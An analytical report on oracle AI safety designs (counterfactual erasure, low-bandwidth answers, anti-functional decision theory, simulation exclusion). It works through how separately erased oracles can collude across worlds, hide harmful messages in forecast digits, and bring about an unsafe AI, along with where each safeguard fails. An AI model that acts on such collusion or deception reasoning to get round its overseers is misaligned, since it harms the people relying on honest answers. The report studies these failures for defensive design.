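Another contest entry accepts that some of the predicted messages will be hostile and tries to limit their influence. After an erasure, people write a message to send back in time. The oracle gives a probability distribution over the messages they might write, and a program draws 100 samples from it. Suppose unsafe AIs wrote ten of them. Nobody reads the individual messages. People only ask questions about the whole list, and the program adds random noise to its replies.

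The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about anyone in it. The noise ensures that changing one entry changes the probability of any reply by at most a small factor. If that factor is 1.01, ten hostile messages can only multiply a reply's probability by between about 0.90 and 1.10. If people let the ten messages at most double the probability of any reply, the hostile AIs have one bit of influence.

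The author's example question is how many of the messages sound panicked. To limit the influence to one bit, the program must add noise averaging about 14 to the count. If each entry may change a probability by only 1%, the noise averages about 100, the length of the list. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the number of hostile messages grows in proportion. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 hostile ones, the noise for one bit is still about 14% of the list. But if only one message in 1,000 is hostile, it falls to about 0.14% (own arithmetic). The method therefore works best when takeovers within the horizon are already unlikely.

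The proposal also assumes that the oracle reports its distribution honestly, so it offers no protection against a deal. Dai replied that it seemed to rule out many of the most desirable uses, including all of his own entries. The author agreed that enough noise to protect a reader would scramble a text completely. He suggested questions with simpler answers, such as a trading policy that stays profitable even if some of the predicted share prices are fake. Traders would then have to decide how many fakes to allow for, and he expected the market to reward whoever was willing to assume the lowest probability of an unsafe AI.

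## What if other oracles are running in that world?

Other oracles can undo the protection that erasure gives, because the random device hides only one oracle's answer. People in the unread world may still get a forecast of the same quantity from somewhere else, and an honest oracle has to predict how they will react to it. At best, this brings back the self-confirming forecasts that the design should prevent. At worst, two oracles lead people to build an unsafe AI that would not otherwise exist.

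### Asking the same question again

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle a question after an erasure. Suppose Alice has a main oracle and a backup, and consults the backup only if the device erases the main oracle's answer. Call that erasure E1 and the erasure of the backup's answer E2. Alice wants to know E(F | E1, E2), the expected value of the quantity F if neither answer reaches anybody. The backup reports exactly that. But the main oracle's best answer is E(F | E1), the expected value of F in a world where Alice is probably reading the backup's forecast.

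The company from their experiment gives an idea of the error. Its profit is 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if people do. The backup forecasts 6. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, people read that 6 in 99 cases out of 100, and the profit rises to 7.8. The main oracle therefore forecasts

0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.78.

Each further backup raises the main oracle's forecast again (own arithmetic).

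| Oracles that Alice would consult in turn | Main oracle's forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 7.78 |
| 3 | 8.86 |
| 4 | 9.51 |
| 10 | 10.45 |

The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-confirming profit, although no oracle in the series gains anything from its own influence.

For some questions, adding backup oracles does not change the forecast. Suppose a student will pass an exam unless somebody tells her that she will fail. The backup predicts a pass, because nobody has told her anything. The main oracle also predicts a pass, because she passes whether or not she hears the backup's prediction. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, however, backups do change the forecast. If the chance of a run is 70% when nobody publishes a forecast, each further backup moves the main forecast up towards 90%. If the chance is 50%, the forecasts fall towards 10% (own arithmetic).

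Alice could promise never to repeat a question. But she still wants the answer, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people in her position will rephrase the question or break it into parts. If the device erases a profit forecast, for example, she can ask about revenue, then about costs, and subtract. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows several questions to share one erasure event, with the reward

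R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)),

where S is the scoring rule and each o is the answer to one question. A single draw then hides profit, revenue and costs together. This works only for questions that Alice thinks of in advance.

Keeping the questions separate is harder if people use the oracle to work out the correct answer. In one training scheme, the label for a question is whatever a person writes after splitting it into smaller questions and asking the same oracle those. An argument can then earn a perfect score by persuading its reader to submit that same argument as the label. The designers could give the reward only when the device has erased all the smaller answers too. The person would then have to work through every smaller question by hand, and if each question splits in two, ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 questions in the last round (own arithmetic).

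### Rival forecasters

Even if Alice never asks twice, other people may be using oracles too. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world where nobody sees its own forecast but people do see the other oracle's. If one forecast isn't self-confirming, the other oracle adjusts to it, and the forecasts stabilize only when both oracles report a self-confirming forecast.

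In the company example, suppose two firms run oracles with separate random devices, each with a 1% chance of erasure. If the rival forecasts o′, the best forecast is

o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o′) + 0.01 × 6.

The two forecasts agree at 10.39, 73% more than the company would earn if nobody published anything (own arithmetic). Both firms hid their answers properly and removed the motive to manipulate, but they still publish almost exactly the forecast that the design should rule out.

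Neither firm would notice this from its scores. Each oracle learns only from its own erased answers, and in 99 of every 100 such cases the rival's forecast was public. The profit was then 10.43, very close to the forecast (own arithmetic). Adding more oracles makes the problem worse, because erasing one answer among many changes little. An oracle that predicts the world without its own answer then predicts almost the same thing as an ordinary oracle.

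An oracle can run into this problem even if it is the only one. Suppose its designers have it predict a world in which it doesn't exist. People in that world have an important question and no oracle, so they build one. The new oracle predicts a world without itself, where people build another, and so on. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that the answers would pass back along this series until they reached a self-confirming answer.

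### Two oracles and four outcomes

The forecasts in these examples go wrong even when the oracles don't cooperate. In December 2019, Armstrong described how oracles could also help each other at people's expense. A counterfactual oracle has no reason of its own to send a harmful message, but it can benefit when people read another oracle's message. Each oracle can therefore send the design for an AI that would give the other the highest possible reward.

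Two oracles running at the same time can bring about an unsafe AI that would not otherwise have existed, whereas the chain of horizons can only hasten one that was already coming.

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a counterfactual oracle. Alice's can send an honest message x₁ or a harmful message y₁, and Bob's can send x₂ or y₂. People who read a harmful message build an unsafe AI. Separate devices erase Alice's answer with probability ε₁ and Bob's with probability ε₂. The table shows what happens if both oracles send their harmful messages and ε₁ and ε₂ are both 1%. The probabilities in it are this report's own calculations.

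| Whose answer goes unread | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | Nobody builds an AI. The scorers treat y₁ and y₂ as ordinary forecasts. |
| Only Alice's | 0.99% | People read y₂ and build an AI, which makes y₁ the best answer. Alice's oracle gets the reward. |
| Only Bob's | 0.99% | People read y₁ and build an AI, which makes y₂ the best answer. Bob's oracle gets the reward. |
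| Neither | 98.01% | People read both harmful messages, and neither oracle gets a reward. |

The AI can meet its obligation without opening a box. If Alice's oracle forecast a company's profit, the AI can set that profit to y₁.

Suppose again that an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 25, and that hiding a harmful message in its last digits shifts the forecast by 1. The next table gives the expected squared error for Alice's oracle when it is scored (own arithmetic). Smaller errors mean higher rewards, and the figures for Bob's oracle are the same with the roles swapped.

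| | Bob's oracle sends x₂ | Bob's oracle sends y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's oracle sends x₁ | 25 | 1.24 |
| Alice's oracle sends y₁ | 26 | 0.26 |

If both oracles are honest, each has an expected error of 25. If both send harmful messages, there is a 99% chance that people read the other oracle's message and the AI reduces the error to zero, and a 1% chance that both messages go unread and the error is 26. The expected error is then 0.26, so both oracles do far better with the harmful messages y₁ and y₂ than with the honest answers x₁ and x₂. People read at least one harmful message 9,999 times out of 10,000.

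The same comparison works for any scoring rule. Suppose Bob's oracle sends y₂. Let G be what Alice's oracle gains by sending y₁ instead of x₁ when people read Bob's message, and let L be what it loses by doing so when both answers go unread. L doesn't depend on what Bob's oracle wrote, since nobody read it. Sending y₁ pays if (1 − ε₂) · G is greater than ε₂ · L, or

G > ε₂ / (1 − ε₂) · L

At an erasure probability of 1%, the gain only has to exceed 1/99 of the loss. Armstrong notes that the factor ε₂ / (1 − ε₂) is small whenever erasure is rare, so he expects the oracles to meet his condition in most cases. As with simulators, making erasure rarer makes the problem worse.

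Armstrong calls the honest pair the selfish outcome and the harmful pair cooperation between the oracles against people, but on these figures both pairs are stable. Alice's oracle does best to be honest if Bob's is, since an error of 25 is better than 26, and to send y₁ if Bob's sends y₂. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. So what Alice's oracle does depends on what it predicts Bob's will do.

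### Why a causal oracle isn't enough

Whether an oracle ignores such deals may depend on its decision theory. Causal decision theory treats the other oracle's message as a fixed fact. Functional decision theory considers what an act causes and also what follows from the agent's whole decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) illustrates the difference with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal. Two agents who know that they both follow functional decision theory cooperate, because they run the same procedure and will therefore reach the same decision.

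*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Nate Soares and Ben Levinstein, makes the same argument about a twin. A player who controls their own algorithm also controls their twin's, because the two are the same. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes the formal difference between causal and functional decision theory. Causal decision theory calculates what would happen if the agent chose a certain act, while functional decision theory calculates what would happen if the agent's decision algorithm selected it.

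Two causal oracles that expect honesty from each other stay honest, and Armstrong considers such a pair safe. But Alice controls only her own oracle. Armstrong assumes that other oracles may have a different design or weaker security, because people could use simpler remedies if they controlled every oracle.

Suppose Bob's oracle follows functional decision theory, and the two oracles know each other's code. Bob's oracle commits to sending y₂. Alice's oracle reads this in the code and takes it as given. Its expected error is now 1.24 if it is honest and 0.26 if it sends y₁, so it sends y₁ for purely causal reasons. The commitment cuts the expected error of Bob's oracle from 25 to 0.26.

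Bob's oracle doesn't have to commit first, as long as it would send y₂ whatever Alice's oracle did and Alice's oracle can predict this. Bob's oracle therefore has an incentive to make its reasoning easy to predict.

Armstrong compares this to extortion, where one side commits itself and the other has to adapt, but he thinks it is closer to trade because both oracles gain. An ideal agent would accept trades and refuse extortion, but the two are hard to tell apart. Oracles are simpler, because people want them to refuse both. Making Alice's oracle functional as well wouldn't help, because then both oracles would be willing to make a deal. They might fail only if several deals were possible and they couldn't settle on one.

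The assumption that two causal oracles are safe together is also weaker than it looks. On the figures in the table, Alice's oracle sends y₁ if it thinks there is more than about a 50.5% chance that Bob's will send y₂. But the AI might do more than set the profit to y₁. If it opens the box, finds an honest answer and arranges a profit that misses that answer by 100, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000 (own arithmetic). A causal oracle would then send y₁ even if it only slightly suspected that Bob's oracle was dishonest.

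It is also unclear how to ensure that an oracle is causal. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* expresses the hope that training will produce causal oracles by default, but notes that a clever non-causal oracle would behave identically on the training examples. Such an oracle could even cooperate with itself. If it expects more questions before the current one is settled, it can give slightly worse forecasts that help its other forecasts come true, reasoning that its other answers come from the same procedure and will help this one in turn.

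Philosophers disagree about whether functional decision theory is sound. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's account of it is wrong. This disagreement hardly matters for Alice, because if Bob's oracle follows the theory, its commitment affects her oracle whether or not the theory is correct.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

Low-bandwidth oracles can collude even if they are causal. Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that people trust any message of up to five bits and want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half is safe alone, but some combinations may not be. The arrangement works if people can check and reward the first oracle before they run the second. Otherwise the oracles can choose halves that are dangerous together.

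Armstrong later described how this could happen if the oracles answer in turn. The first oracle picks a harmless-looking fragment of a message, and the next one sees it and completes the message. Both oracles gain if people then build an AI that rewards them before their episodes end. The same reasoning applies to a longer series of oracles with smaller fragments. The oracles don't need an unusual decision theory, because the first fragment causes the next oracle to continue the message.

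Counterfactual oracles don't fail in this way. They are rewarded only when nobody reads their answers, so an AI that appears only when people read those answers can't reward them. To cooperate, they would have to help each other across possible worlds. If low-bandwidth oracles answer simultaneously, without seeing each other's answers, they are safe if they use causal decision theory but dangerous if they use functional decision theory.

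### Stock prices and crop yields

In all of these deals, an oracle chooses its message to get a reward. A commenter replying to Armstrong described a case without choice or reward. One oracle predicts stock prices and another predicts crop yields. Each simulates the world as it would be without its own output and reports the numbers it finds.

Suppose the stock oracle's numbers happen to encode the program of an unsafe AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people read those numbers and the AI comes into existence. It takes control of farming and arranges the harvests so that the yields encode its program. The crop oracle accurately reports these yields. In the stock oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast, and the same AI comes into existence and manipulates the stock market until the prices encode its program. The stock oracle accurately reports these prices.

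Both forecasts are correct about the worlds they describe, and each makes the other correct. Neither oracle has a goal beyond accuracy or reasons about the other's motives. The commenter concludes that an oracle can't avoid this problem by caring only about the current question or by following causal decision theory.

A pair of ordinary forecasts is also consistent, however. If the stock oracle reports ordinary prices, the crop oracle has no AI to predict, and vice versa. So accuracy alone doesn't determine which pair the oracles report. That depends on how they handle simulating each other. If they start from ordinary forecasts and adjust step by step, nothing moves them towards the hostile pair, but if they search widely for any consistent pair, they might find the hostile one. The example therefore shows that the hostile pair is possible, but not how likely it is.

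### One random draw for everyone

If every oracle used the same random draw, all the problems that come from separate erasures would disappear, because either the device would erase all the answers or people would read them all. This would remove the two rows of Armstrong's table where people read only one message, which are the only cases in which a harmful message earns a reward. Alice's oracle would have an expected error of 25 if it were honest and 26 if it weren't, whatever Bob's oracle did. The rival forecasters would both report 6.

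This is a direct fix that doesn't depend on any decision theory, but it requires every oracle's operator to take part, including competitors and people who run oracles in secret. The operators would also have to agree in advance on when each draw happens and which answers it covers. If one firm's forecast stays public while the device erases another's, the original problem remains.

Armstrong points out that building only one oracle, or using one erasure event for everything, helps only if the oracle is sure that people have done so. Otherwise, it might suspect that other oracles exist, and design an AI that would search for them and reward those that had done the same. A commenter gave the example of an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather. If it suspects that there are others, it could reply with a message that persuades people to reward all oracles that send such messages. The commenter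 worried that this could happen early in the development of oracles, because an oracle that knows less about the world is less sure that it is alone.

Armstrong replied that the message would have to produce an AI before the other oracle's answer was read. He thought the probability of this wasn't too high at first, although it depends on how many digits the oracle can use.

The two-oracle figures let us estimate how certain Alice's oracle must be that people won't read a harmful message from another oracle when its own answer goes unread. Let r be the probability that they do. If the resulting AI only sets the profit to y₁, then y₁ is the better answer when r is more than one half, so the shared draw can fail quite often without doing harm. If the AI opens the box and makes an honest forecast miss by 100, y₁ is better when r is more than about 1 in 10,000 (own arithmetic). The digits of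 a forecast can also carry a message with a loss much smaller than 1, which lowers the threshold further. A shared draw therefore protects strongly against plain forecasting feedback but less well against AIs that punish honest forecasts.

### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's other remedy changes how Alice's oracle reasons, so it needs no cooperation from Bob. Agents who can't communicate make an acausal trade when each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Armstrong already had a simple way of breaking such trades. In *“Fully” acausal trade*, he explains that it works for a copy of oneself in the next universe, which one will never interact with, but fails for a copy in the next room, because the two interact after making their decisions. Oracles on the same planet are like copies in the next room, since an AI that arises from Bob's message can probably find out what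 Alice's oracle wrote.

His newer design is an anti-functional oracle, which mixes functional and causal reasoning. Alice's oracle first assumes that its algorithm gives a default answer, such as a blank. Like a functional agent, it applies this assumption to every copy and simulation of itself and works out how the rest of the world would respond. Then, like a causal agent, it holds that world fixed and picks its own best answer.

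If the default is a blank, Bob's oracle gains nothing from y₂, because Alice's oracle will never send a harmful message in return. The predicted answer from Bob's oracle is therefore x₂, and the best reply to x₂ is x₁. The deal fails even if Bob's oracle would have accepted it.

The oracle's choice depends on the default. If the designers had picked y₁, the oracle would have predicted the reply y₂ and then chosen y₁ itself. Armstrong notes that in a stag hunt against itself, an anti-functional agent ends up doing whatever its default was.

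Bob's oracle can also try to defeat the design by pretending that y₂ is inevitable. If Alice's oracle believes that Bob's would send y₂ even in response to a blank, its causal step leads it to y₁. Armstrong compares this to hostage-takers who insist that they will kill their hostages whatever happens. He says Alice's oracle must recognise that Bob's oracle gains nothing by sending y₂ in response to a blank, and must not be fooled if an earlier agent built Bob's oracle to send only y₂. He gives no method for doing either. But Alice's oracle doesn't have to tell extortion from fair trade, because his design ignores both.

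One commenter doubted the first step of the argument. Supposing that Alice's oracle will give a blank answer doesn't imply that Bob's oracle will predict a blank answer. If Bob's oracle still predicts y₁, it may still send y₂.

The commenter who described the stock and crop oracles proposed a related repair that drops the causal step. Each oracle imagines that its own algorithm outputs nothing, searches its simulation for every process with the same logical structure, and blanks those outputs too. The commenter compared this to editing a simulated world whenever anything in it computes the millionth digit of pi, so that the result is always 7. Maths books in that world would give the digit as 7, and their counts of the 7s would be off by one. The oracle would edit its own output in the same way.

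If one of two oracles is blanked out, the other is alone and safe, and the commenter extends this to any number of oracles by induction. The extension is plausible for hostile messages, because each oracle predicts a world in which the others have already given safe answers. But ordinary feedback remains if the oracles use different algorithms. In the company example, the oracle left on its own forecasts 6, people read that forecast, and the oracle that blanked itself out therefore forecasts 7.78 (own arithmetic). The commenter also admits that it is unclear what counts as the same computation.

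Armstrong's design gives the same figure and also illustrates his warning that an anti-functional oracle behaves as if it had an incorrect view of reality. Alice's oracle assumes that its own output will be blank, predicts that Bob's will forecast 6, and so forecasts 7.78. But Bob's oracle, if it can follow this reasoning, responds to 7.78 with a forecast of 8.84 (own arithmetic). Alice's oracle has then given the best reply to a forecast of 6 that Bob's never made. Armstrong calls this the price of rejecting all offers and forcing others to adjust.

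He sorts combinations of oracles into those that seem safe and those that could be dangerous:

| Oracles running together | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual, all causal | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual, all anti-functional except one | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual, some anti-functional and some causal | Seems safe |
| Some functional and some causal | Could be dangerous |
| All functional | Could be dangerous |
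| Low-bandwidth, answering at the same time in isolation | As for counterfactual oracles |
| Low-bandwidth, answering in turn | Could be dangerous |
| Episodic, with no overlap between episodes | Seems safe |

These verdicts concern deals between oracles. They don't cover the feedback that raises the company forecast, which affects purely causal oracles too.

People could also remove the other oracles from the imagined world, for example by having the oracle assume that nobody can build one. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes two difficulties with this. No random draw produces such a world, so the oracle can't be trained on cases from it. The world may also differ too much from ours. Safety research written in a world without AI could still be useful, but that world would offer little guidance on how to delay a dangerous AI. Deciding what counts as an oracle is also hard, since trading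 programs already act on predictions and people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine.

A commenter suggested keeping the oracles in the imagined world but assuming that nobody can read their predictions. People there would have no reason to build a replacement, and the rest of their world would stay closer to ours. Alternatively, the oracle could make its forecast as if a much simpler forecaster with fixed probabilities had taken its place. Its forecast would then be a single step away from the simple one, and it would not search for a self-confirming value. Somebody would have to choose the simple forecaster, and the oracle must not influence that choice.

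Armstrong's anti-functional oracle would need continuing supervision even if its reasoning worked. He says it follows a bad decision theory for any AI that people want to act well in the world. It betrays its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor fills a large box only for people who will leave a small one behind, and the anti-functional agent takes both. An agent that noticed these losses would try to design a successor that reasons differently, so its designers would have to keep further training or self-modification from removing the trait. The oracle must also be told which copy it is. If it didn't know, it would choose one policy for all its copies, and so might make the deals that the design forbids.

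## Can simulators and hostile agents be kept out of the predicted world?

Simulators and hostile agents can be only partly kept out of the predicted world. Designers can remove some worlds from the oracle's beliefs, edit the world it predicts, or have it refuse to answer when that world contains a manipulator. Each of these methods leaves at least one source of influence in place, and all of them depend on definitions that nobody has supplied. Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers limits the damage that simulators, unsafe AIs and other oracles can do, but it doesn't keep them out.

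### Telling the oracle where it is

Armstrong's anti-functional oracle and a causal oracle both need to know which copy they are. Suppose Alice and Bob run two copies of the same oracle, and neither copy knows whose it is. Each copy then has to choose the answer that would be best if both gave it. In the deal between Alice's and Bob's oracles, that answer is the harmful message, so both copies send it even though they reason causally. A copy that knows it is Alice's can treat Bob's answer as fixed, so it has no reason to be dishonest if it expects Bob's copy to be honest.

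Armstrong would therefore tell the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that if it isn't, it should behave as if it were.

A commenter asked what is special about "this box". If people train the oracle by supervised learning, a distant superintelligence could have generated the current question and every training example by simulating the oracle's surroundings, including a box.

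Armstrong answered that the designers could use the oracle's prior to rule out simulated worlds. The oracle's observations fit both a world where it belongs to a galaxy in a universe that stretches for billions of light years and one where it exists inside another AI that produces the same observations. The designers would give every world of the second kind a weight of zero. He conceded that this fails against a superintelligence that can simulate the whole reachable universe, but thought it would work against most others.

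The commenter replied that this assumes the designers control the prior before they build the oracle. If they scale up an ordinary training process, they can't get the same protection by putting the instruction into the question, because the simulated copies may receive it too. The answer with the lowest loss in the simulation may still be whatever the superintelligence wants.

Bayes' rule shows when each of them is right. Suppose the oracle gives simulators odds of 1 to 10,000. An instruction in the question multiplies those odds by

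P(instruction | simulated) / P(instruction | real).

Simulators who copy the question also copy the instruction, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of being in a simulation don't change. But if the simulation hypotheses start with zero weight, they stay at zero whatever the oracle observes. Armstrong is therefore right about an oracle with explicit hypotheses, if its designers can recognise the simulations among them and set their weights to zero in advance. When an oracle gets its beliefs from training, the commenter is right, because the oracle treats the instruction as one more piece of data.

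Simulations would be hard to recognise even if the hypotheses were explicit. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis is a program, and nothing in the program marks it as a simulation. The designers would need a test that can tell, from a program that runs a universe, whether the oracle's observations come from a computer that someone in that universe built to deceive the oracle. Zoo Earths would still pass this test. If the test wrongly excluded the true hypothesis, the mistake would be permanent, because no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero.

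The designers also have to decide which simulations to exclude. Matolcsi thinks it is not enough to have the oracle assume that the people around it exist. This would rule out the simulations that need the least computation, which contain only the oracle and its observations, but the oracle could still conclude that it and its users are all simulated together. Many of a civilisation's most important decisions probably come before it spreads beyond the nearest stars, and simulating everyone on one planet would be worth the computation if it could influence the future of a whole universe.

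### Caring only about the real world

A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggests changing the oracle's goal instead of its beliefs. The oracle would aim to give accurate answers to its makers in the base universe, the one that nobody is simulating, and would be indifferent to how well it does in simulations.

This copies the logic of the erasure event. Let I_B equal 1 if the oracle is in the base universe and 0 if it is in a simulation, and let the reward be

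R″ = I_E · I_B · R.

If the hidden answer affects neither factor, the original derivation still holds, and with squared error the best answer is o = E(F | E, base universe) (own derivation). The oracle could be 99% sure it is in a simulation and still give an honest forecast, because it would get no reward for matching what simulators show it.

A device in the box sets I_E, and the scorer can read it, but no device can measure I_B, because a simulated device would give the same reading as a real one. If our world is the base universe, I_B is 1 in every training example, so including it doesn't change the training reward. Training therefore can't teach the oracle to be indifferent to simulations, and the designers would have to specify the goal directly.

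*Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes between oracles that know the real world but aim to predict another, and oracles that mistake the other world for the real one. It argues that the altered goal is much easier to produce, because random erasures can train it. But it also argues that an oracle with altered beliefs would be safer, since an AI that doesn't know it can affect the world is easier to keep from doing harm. Removing a fact from a model reliably is hard, and the oracle might work out its own existence from as little as knowing that machines can make predictions. One commenter disliked impairing an AI's thinking at all, calling such designs "just begging to be broken", and preferred to give it an unusual goal.

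Matolcsi himself suggests weighing each possible world by how much depends on the decision there, which needs no list of forbidden worlds. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for every real one, and a million times as much depends on the real one's answer as on each simulated one's. The real universe then gets 99.9% of the weight (own arithmetic). Some simulations would keep their influence, because a civilisation that rules a huge universe could run very large ones or give simulated people rewards outside the simulation. Matolcsi considers this a fair deal, not a trick. But someone would have to estimate the stakes and build them into the question, because the score depends only on accuracy.

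Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, it would remove only the simulators. It would not remove an unsafe AI that takes over Alice's computers next week, or Bob's oracle, because both are in the base universe.

### Blanking out every copy

The commenter who described the stock and crop oracles would edit the predicted world to blank the oracle's own output and that of every equivalent computation. This is like changing the millionth digit of pi to 7 wherever a simulation computes it.

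This would break a link between oracles that a commenter on *Oracle paper* described. Let K* be the event that some earlier oracle gave an answer that led to its release. An oracle that is considering such an answer itself may reason that similar oracles would have made the same choice, so that

P(K* | it gives such an answer) > P(K*).

If an earlier oracle is free, it may release the current one just before shutdown, while the episode is still running. The current oracle's answer causes none of this, but it raises the oracle's estimate of its chance of release. If the oracle instead assumes that every equivalent computation returned a blank, its choice is no longer evidence about what the earlier ones did.

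Blanking also prevents several deals with the oracle. An unsafe AI that opens the box in the predicted world finds a blank, so it can't make any reward for the oracle depend on what the oracle wrote. Simulators who run a copy of the oracle also see a blank, so they can't punish it for giving an answer other than the one they want.

Blanking stops simulators and the unsafe AI from rewarding or punishing the oracle, but the oracle still predicts whatever they do. Simulators can still set a profit figure in advance, and the unsafe AI can still write the message that Alice was going to send to her past self.

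### What counts as the same computation?

*two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that if a program is certain to return X, supposing that it returns Y means reasoning about a logically incoherent world, as does supposing that the millionth digit of pi is 7 when it is not. Ordinary logic can prove anything from a contradiction, so an oracle that deduced the consequences of "my output is blank" could justify any forecast. Editing the simulation avoids this because it only changes particular results as they occur.

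The editor then needs to know which results to change. Someone in the simulation might calculate 2 × pi to a million places and print it in a book. That calculation doesn't produce pi's millionth digit directly, but anyone can get the digit by halving the result. If the editor leaves the book alone, the simulated world contains reference works that contradict each other. If the editor changes it, the same argument applies to 3 × pi and every other number from which someone could recover the digit.

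It is unclear whether an oracle is being simulated by a smaller network that a rival trained to imitate it, a program that prints its forecast rounded to the nearest ten, or an analyst who asks herself what the oracle would say and gets it nearly right. Functional decision theory has the same difficulty. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* explains that two decision processes are subjunctively dependent if they involve the same calculation. This can happen through ordinary causation, as when one person works out a sum and tells another the result, or without it, as when a predictor in Newcomb's problem anticipates a choice. How to find out which processes depend on which others is unsolved. No general procedure can determine whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output, so any practical rule has to rely on partial resemblance.

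A narrow rule for which outputs to treat as blank misses oracles that use a different algorithm, which is why the company forecast stayed at 7.78 when only one of two different oracles imagined itself blank. A broad rule blanks too much. If an accountant reached the same forecast as the oracle by the same steps, the rule would blank her report too, and the oracle would describe a company run without accounts. This problem gets worse as oracles improve, if good forecasters tend to reason alike.

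A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggested identifying oracles by their goal instead of their code. Let D be the statement that people get no usable answer from any oracle whose goal is to score well on the assumption that D is true. The oracle then predicts a world in which D holds. This self-referential definition covers rivals that have different code but the same goal. It does not cover a rival that tries to predict the real world. One of the post's authors thought the result would be comparable to replacing the oracle with a simpler system.

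### Refusing to answer

Designers could also have the oracle look for manipulators and return an error when it finds one. The commenter with the pi example worked this out for an imaginary computer that knows the exact state of the rest of the universe, simulates everything except itself, and assumes that its own output is all zeros.

In the simplest version, people build a detector for unsafe AI in the real world, and the oracle returns an error if the detector's simulated copy goes off. The next version looks for a dangerous capability. If only molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) could break through the oracle's physical defences, a program that recognised such machines in a precise description of the world could trigger the error. The program would also trigger the error if people built the machines for harmless reasons within the prediction horizon.

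In the most ambitious version, a program searches the simulated world for any process that is reasoning about how to influence the oracle's output, and returns an error if it finds one.

A search for purposes would flag Alice herself. In the commenter's example, the oracle reports whatever someone in the simulated world types on a particular keyboard. People there run a medical trial and type in the results. The keyboard doesn't need to be plugged into anything, because they type only to influence a world outside the simulation. Alice writes her weekly message to her past self for the same reason. The most useful questions depend on people who are trying to influence the output, and the search can't distinguish them from an unsafe AI with the same plan.

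The commenter proposes exempting any optimiser that runs on neurons. People could then type what they liked, while the oracle would return an error for an AI running on chips. The commenter admits this relies on hoping that the unsafe AI is not made of neurons and cannot build a copy of itself from neurons without setting off the detector.

The exemption has other gaps. A hostile government consists of people with neurons, so it could write Alice's message for her. Simulators could also qualify if they are living creatures that evolved in their own universe. The designers could limit the exemption to human brains, but they would then have to define a human brain. An AI might also persuade a person to type for it. The exemption covers the typing, so the detector would have to catch the persuasion, which is computed on chips.

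A search for purposes also misses influence that nobody intends. The two firms whose oracles settled on a profit of 10.39 were both trying to forecast accurately, so the oracles would return no error. A shared erasure draw would still be necessary. In the stock and crop example, neither oracle has goals, but the AI that their numbers bring about arranges harvests to copy itself, and the detector could catch that.

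An oracle that doesn't know the exact state of the universe has many hypotheses, and some of them will always contain a manipulator. If it returned an error whenever it found one, it would return an error every time. It could instead discard the suspicious hypotheses and answer from the rest, which is close to asking a language model for text from a world without advanced AI. Suppose hypotheses with an unsafe AI have 10% of the weight, and the detector catches 99% of them. The ones it misses have 0.1% of the original weight, or about 0.11% after rescaling (own arithmetic). The oracle could also report how much weight it discarded, which would be a useful warning.

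That figure is probably too optimistic. The AIs that get past the detector would be the ones best at hiding their purpose, so its failures wouldn't be random. A short horizon would reduce the weight of unsafe AIs before the search began, but nobody has a program that can recognise a purpose in a description of atoms.

### A short list of answers

The remaining approach is to allow that manipulators may choose the answer, but limit their options. If people combine erasure with a low-bandwidth oracle that answers in 10 bits, a manipulator who controls the answer can only select one of 2^10 = 1,024 options that people wrote themselves, vastly fewer than a single sentence of free text would allow.

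A short list of options also makes it harder for simulators to control the answer. If an oracle reports its most likely answer, simulators with almost no weight may be able to dictate a long text. With 1,024 options, the honest hypothesis gives its best guess a probability of at least 1/1,024, so the simulators need at least 0.1% of the weight, and they need a third if that guess has a probability of one half (own arithmetic).

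Erasure adds something that a short list lacks. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which of a list L of companies will perform best, with the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the named company achieves. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. Suppose the list is the 26 companies from their experiment, and naming a company raises its profit by 30%. The top company would earn 25 if nobody heard the answer, but any of the first six would come top if the oracle named it, since even the sixth would rise from 20 to 26 (own arithmetic). A low-bandwidth oracle gets full marks for any of the six. If it is scored only after an erasure, just the first is correct.

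They call a question top answer preserving if its best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. The two designs give the same answer to such questions, so adding erasure doesn't change it.

When an oracle gives advice about what to do, erasure needs an extra step, because people have to carry out an option before anyone can score it. In one entry in *Contest*, people carry out a random option from the list after each erasure, and the oracle earns that option's score if it had picked the same one. If the picks differ, the entry sets the reward to minus infinity, which would make every answer equally bad. A reward of zero would work if all scores are positive. With 1,024 options and an erasure probability of 1%, people would carry out and score the oracle's own pick after an erasure only about once in 100,000 questions (own arithmetic).

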